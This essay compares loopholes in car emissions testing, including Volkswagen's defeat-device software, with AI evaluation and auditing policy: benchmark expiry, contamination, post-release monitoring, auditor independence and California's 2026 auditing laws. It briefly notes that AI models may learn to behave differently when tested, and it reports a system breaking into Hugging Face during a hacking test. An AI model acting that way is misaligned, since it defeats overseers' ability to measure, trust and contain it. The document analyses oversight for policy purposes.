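The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) lasted just under 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres. A driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds with the car's wheels on rollers while instruments analysed the exhaust. The pattern was gentle. The car took 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h in the town section, and it stood still for almost a quarter of the whole test.

Any laboratory could repeat this pattern, but manufacturers could also design for it. Engines that switch off at a standstill usually saved more fuel in the test than on the road, because most drivers spend less of a journey stationary. The rollers had to imitate air and tyre resistance, which the manufacturer measured beforehand on a test track. The rules let it choose the lightest version of the model, pump the tyres up hard and tape over gaps in the bodywork. It could then declare a CO2 figure up to 4% below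 the laboratory result.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared the official figures with fuel records for about a million cars. New cars emitted about 9% more CO2 than their official figures in 2001 and about 42% more in 2015. Fuel use is proportional to CO2 emissions, so a new car officially rated at 5 litres per 100 km would have used about 5.5 litres in 2001 and 7.1 in 2015.

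The gap between official and real-world emissions grew over time, so the official figures also overstated the decline. The official average for new cars fell from about 170 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2001 to 120 in 2015, a drop of 29%. Adding the ICCT's estimate of the gap gives roughly 185 in 2001 and 170 in 2015, a drop of 8%. The ICCT attributed most of the gap's growth to manufacturers' increasing use of loopholes in the test.

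### Volkswagen on the road

Diesel cars had a separate problem with nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. In 2011 the European Commission's research centre reported that diesels driven on the road emitted several times the legal limit. It had measured the emissions with portable instruments that fit inside a car.

In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University, with funding from the ICCT, used similar instruments on three diesels in California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had passed emissions tests on rollers in a California government laboratory.

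Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, then confessed in September 2015 after the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to approve its 2016 diesels. Software in about 11 million cars worldwide detected the conditions of a laboratory test, such as a steering wheel that never turned, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test.

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, use the case as a warning for AI. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently during tests, but an AI model may learn to do this without anyone intending it.

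Exploiting the fuel test was mostly legal, whereas Volkswagen's software was fraud. Exposing the two practices required a measurement closer to ordinary driving, made by people the manufacturer had not chosen, and an agency that could refuse to let the cars be sold. Repeating the laboratory tests more carefully would not have revealed either practice.

### What replaced the old cycle

In September 2017, the EU began to replace the NEDC with a new laboratory cycle called the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) and a Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test on public roads.

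| | NEDC | WLTP | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Laboratory | Laboratory | Public roads |
| Duration | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 90 to 120 minutes |
| Time standing still | About 24% | About 13% | Depends on traffic |
| Main use | Fuel, CO2 and pollutants | Fuel, CO2 and pollutants | Nitrogen oxides and particles |

Work on both replacements began before the Volkswagen scandal. United Nations experts had agreed on the new cycle in March 2014, and the Commission had been working on a road test since 2011. The scandal made delay harder to defend, but governments still weakened the road test a month later. The Commission had proposed that new diesel models could at first exceed the nitrogen oxide limit by 60% on the road. Governments settled on 110%, so a car could emit 168 milligrams per kilometre against a limit of 80. Even so, diesels approved under the road test emit far less nitrogen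 oxide in traffic than earlier ones.

Fuel figures improved less. New cars now record their fuel use, and in March 2024 the Commission published the first results, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars used 23.7% more fuel than their official figures and diesels 18.1% more. The ICCT's separate estimates for Germany show the gap growing again, from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022. The two datasets cover different drivers, but the German trend suggests that the new test was becoming less accurate within a few years.

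Plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery or on fuel, have by far the largest gap. The Commission found that they emitted 3.5 times as much CO2 as their official figures. The official figure assumes a certain share of electric driving. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on petrol and none on its battery. If the rules assume 80% electric driving, its official figure is 30 grams. If its owner does only 30% of their driving on electricity, the real figure is 105 grams.

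The campaign group Transport & Environment calculated from later EU data that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted almost five times their official figure. Larger batteries had lowered the official figures, but real emissions had hardly changed. The EU has used this kind of evidence to reduce the share of electric driving assumed in the official figures, in two steps scheduled to begin in 2025 and 2027.

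### Expiry dates

Regulators kept the NEDC for years after its faults were obvious, partly because they had no obligation to reconsider it. Gasser and colleagues propose that every major AI evaluation framework lapse on a fixed date unless a review confirms that it still measures what it should. Reviewers would look for warning signs, such as a sudden rise to top scores, or scores that improve while results in real use do not. They would also check whether test questions had entered models' training data. OpenAI disclosed that this had happened with several benchmarks for GPT-4.

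Developers train new versions of AI models with the tests in mind, and they release new versions much more often than carmakers release new engines. Gasser and colleagues expect AI tests to lose reliability especially fast because, they argue, models adapt while evaluators are testing them. This goes too far, since taking a test does not by itself change a model.

Expiry dates make old and new results hard to compare. The WLTP gave CO2 figures about a fifth higher than the NEDC for the same car, so for several years the EU needed figures from both. The EU planned to set its targets for 2025 and 2030 as percentage cuts from carmakers' 2021 figures, so a high figure in 2021 would make the targets easier to meet. In 2018 the Commission found that manufacturers were declaring WLTP values on average 4.5% above their own measurements. The EU then based the starting point on the measured values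 instead. Using both tests for a time can preserve comparisons, but somebody has to check that the figures used to link them aren't manipulated.

Expiry can also remove a weak rule before anyone has a better one. If the American workplace chemical limits of 1971 had lapsed automatically, workers would have had no legal limit for hundreds of substances after the 1989 update failed. It would be safer to let only the benefit of passing a test expire and keep the duty to be safe. In the EU, for example, a standard's presumption of conformity could expire while the AI Act's own requirements remained in force.

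Legislators may prefer a looser review requirement. California's SB 813, a 2026 law on AI auditing, originally required a state commission to review its standards "at least annually". California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records an amendment that changed this to "regularly", so that the commission would not be constantly reviewing a growing number of standards. The concern is reasonable, but "regularly" could mean once every ten years.

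### Revision planned in advance

Another way to avoid a frozen test is to agree on changes before anybody needs them. Gasser and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which accepts "predetermined change control plans" for medical devices that use AI. Suppose a company sells software that finds strokes on brain scans and expects to retrain it every year. Its plan would describe the retraining, the tests each new version must pass and how the company will assess the effects of the changes. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release those versions without a new application each time.

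This is a weaker precedent than Gasser and colleagues suggest. They describe the plans as a requirement, but manufacturers can choose whether to file one. More importantly, the plan lets the product change while the agreed test stays much the same. An AI version would also have to specify when and how the test would change.

When European governments agreed to let new diesel models exceed the nitrogen oxide limit by 110% in road tests, they also agreed to cut that allowance to 50% from 2020. The cut took effect, and a later rule reduced the allowance to 10% for models approved from September 2023. When steps are scheduled in advance, reformers don't need to win a new vote for each one, and opponents have to persuade legislators to cancel it. Carmakers' associations tried this in 2025 by asking the EU to drop the second scheduled correction for plug-in hybrids.

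People can schedule only the changes they foresee. A 2023 plan for testing chatbots might have included harder questions every year but no tests for agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

### Several measures and no total

Volkswagen's cars did well on one measure and terribly on another, and an average of the two would have hidden this. Gasser and colleagues want evaluators to report counterbalancing measures separately instead of adding them up. For software that screens job applicants, they suggest measuring how well it identifies suitable people, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it performs equally well with applicants from other places or periods. Improving one of these can worsen another, and buyers should be able to see that.

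Moving away from single scores would be a big change for AI, where HELM Safety's average and MLCommons' planned "risk label" both condense many results into one. Gasser and colleagues acknowledge that single scores appeal to regulators, who want clear thresholds, and to buyers, who want to compare products.

A company with many results can advertise only the flattering ones. If ten unrelated tests each place a tenth of models in the top group, an average model has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of reaching the top group on at least one, and its developer can truthfully call it a leader in safety. The EU avoids this with cars by requiring each model to pass both a laboratory test and a road test, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on the other. AI regulators could do the same, but they would have to agree on a minimum for every measure, which most AI standards do not set. More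 compulsory tests would also cost small developers proportionally more.

### Learning from what happens after release

Monitoring of AI systems after release still lags behind testing before release. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose connecting the two. They include researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic and universities. They want tests that reflect real use, are repeatedly improved, and are run by permanent institutions. For example, if monitoring shows that an AI system writes working code that users often misunderstand, developers could add a test of the code's readability and later check whether misunderstandings become rarer.

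Parts of medicine already work this way. Reports to an American database of vaccine side effects helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and health authorities changed the recommended dosage for boys aged 12 to 17. Reports of medical devices failing for patients of some races led to new guidelines on which patients companies should include in trials. Weidinger and colleagues also note that Europe widened its concept of car safety to include pedestrians and cyclists, so this kind of learning can change the target property as well as the test.

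California's SB 53 is the main American example of mandatory AI incident reporting. The Carnegie Endowment's report on the law, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), describes a dilemma in which regulating early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. The report adds that California's first decisions about implementing the law, such as how to sort incident reports, will influence how the state manages AI risks for years. Even a law designed to gather evidence can therefore entrench early choices.

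Incident counts can mislead because they depend on how hard people look. A company that has 10 serious incidents and detects 80% of them reports eight, while one that has 50 and detects 10% reports five and looks safer. The fuel meters in European cars avoid this problem by recording every journey automatically, but no equivalent device records what people do with a chatbot's advice.

Developers may not notice incidents that their own tests cause. In the summer of 2026, a system using OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to the test. Reports from victims and customers are therefore a useful check on reports from developers.

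Cost and time are the main obstacles to the larger programme of evaluation science. Running the HELM benchmark suite once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took about 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. Studies of people, such as the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, take longer still. Good research can also go unused. The Commission's own scientists reported the diesel problem in 2011, six years before the road test became compulsory.

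### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes AI evaluators as a new profession whose members audit systems for the companies that make them. An evaluator who depends on a developer for the next contract has a reason to be lenient.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse between AI companies and their auditors. It would accredit auditing firms under government supervision, fund them with voluntary fees from AI companies, and decide which firm audits which company.

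The best evidence for this design comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, when the true share was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show how well independent assignment would work without the rechecks. The auditors also had a defined quantity to measure, which most AI auditors would not have.

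Companies could decline to join the clearinghouse, a weakness the Gujarat experiment did not have. It might still succeed if large buyers or insurers insisted on its audits. Accreditation could also make the first approved methods hard to displace. The engineers who exposed Volkswagen had no special licence and needed none, because anybody can get hold of a car and drive it. Outside evaluators of AI often need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model or to test it without safeguards, so a right of access may matter more than a licence.

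Anthropic has taken different positions on licensing evaluators. Its policy framework of June 2026, which the Assembly committee quotes, would require developers to engage independent evaluators and let them publish their concerns. It also suggests exploring a licensing system and pooled funding. According to The Next Web, Politico published a draft bill in October that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. A discussion draft from members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would instead have a federal centre license auditors, who would check large developers twice a year.

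Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the leading AI companies. The companies would volunteer their models to it for testing before release. Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety institute and now runs an AI company, objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured. He wants the government to publish a set of tests alongside its classified ones, and federal agencies to buy only products with results from them.

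Critics usually object that publishing tests shows adversaries what to evade. Taylor replies that cryptographers publish their algorithms and the public trusts them more for it. But a published cipher still relies on a secret key, and a published benchmark has no equivalent. AILuminate is a closer parallel because it publishes its method and keeps its questions secret.

### The California laws

California approved two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 provides for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors with rules on their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Illinois had gone further in July by requiring annual outside audits of major frontier developers. A newer California bill, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in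 the major AI companies, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). Auditors working inside a company would see more of what it does, but might come to share its outlook.

Supporters of SB 813 liked that a standing commission could update its standards without a new law. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry that uses AI, and that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts. The past record of such bodies makes that expertise only partly reassuring. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, had an interest in the outcome. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, called Fathom "an entity with hopes of becoming" one of the private organisations that the bill would authorise.

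OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). That reasoning supports avoiding early lock-in, but it could also justify waiting indefinitely.

### When the audit becomes the proxy

Audits may themselves become something companies buy to look safe. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model how a company can meet every visible requirement and still do too little to prevent harm. In their model, a company sells an AI system to a customer who demands a minimum of documentation. The regulator can fine the company only if it receives evidence of harm. Extra documentation costs money and makes a fine more likely, so the company stops at the minimum. A customer who cannot easily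 switch suppliers also monitors the system less, because finding a fault would not help much.

In their numerical example, the chance of harm starts at 60%. The company can lower it by an amount e, but each further reduction costs more than the last. It stops where the cost of a little more safety equals the saving in expected fines, which in this example is where:

e = H + Δ

H is the pressure from the company's own documents and the customer's monitoring, and Δ is the pressure from independent audits. With no audits and a customer who finds it very hard to switch, e is 0.23, which leaves a 37% chance of harm. Making it easier to switch reduces the chance of harm to 27%. Audits with a Δ of about 0.42 eliminate the harm, however hard it is for the customer to switch.

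These numbers are illustrative, and the model has only one company and one period. Its most useful feature is that Δ measures how effective audits are, not how many take place. A company that decides what its auditor may see or publish could pay for an audit every year, and Δ would stay close to zero. Burnat and Davidson warn that auditors and their clients can share an interest in the appearance of rigour.

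Some of the new laws lean towards what auditors can easily verify. An early version of SB 813 defined its minimum standard by safety, efficacy, reliability and security. In July 2026 the Assembly committee proposed defining it instead by "operational effectiveness" and the design of a company's internal controls. According to Xinhua, both California laws now define an audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Illinois auditors must also report on compliance and internal controls. A developer could therefore pass an audit even if its model is dangerous, as it could under the EU's quality management standard.

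The July text of SB 813 had two protections against this. It included a higher tier of standards that would require "demonstrable outcomes", and it made an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm. The evidence rule would have made it harder for AI companies to use compliance as a defence in court, as chemical companies did with exposure limits.

Much will depend on the methods auditors adopt first. Before it became law, the text of the California Legislature's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* required auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards". Business groups that opposed the bill had called the existing system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". California does not have to open its register until 1 January 2029. If auditors start work in Illinois before then, their methods may be the widely recognised ones by the time California starts registering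 them.
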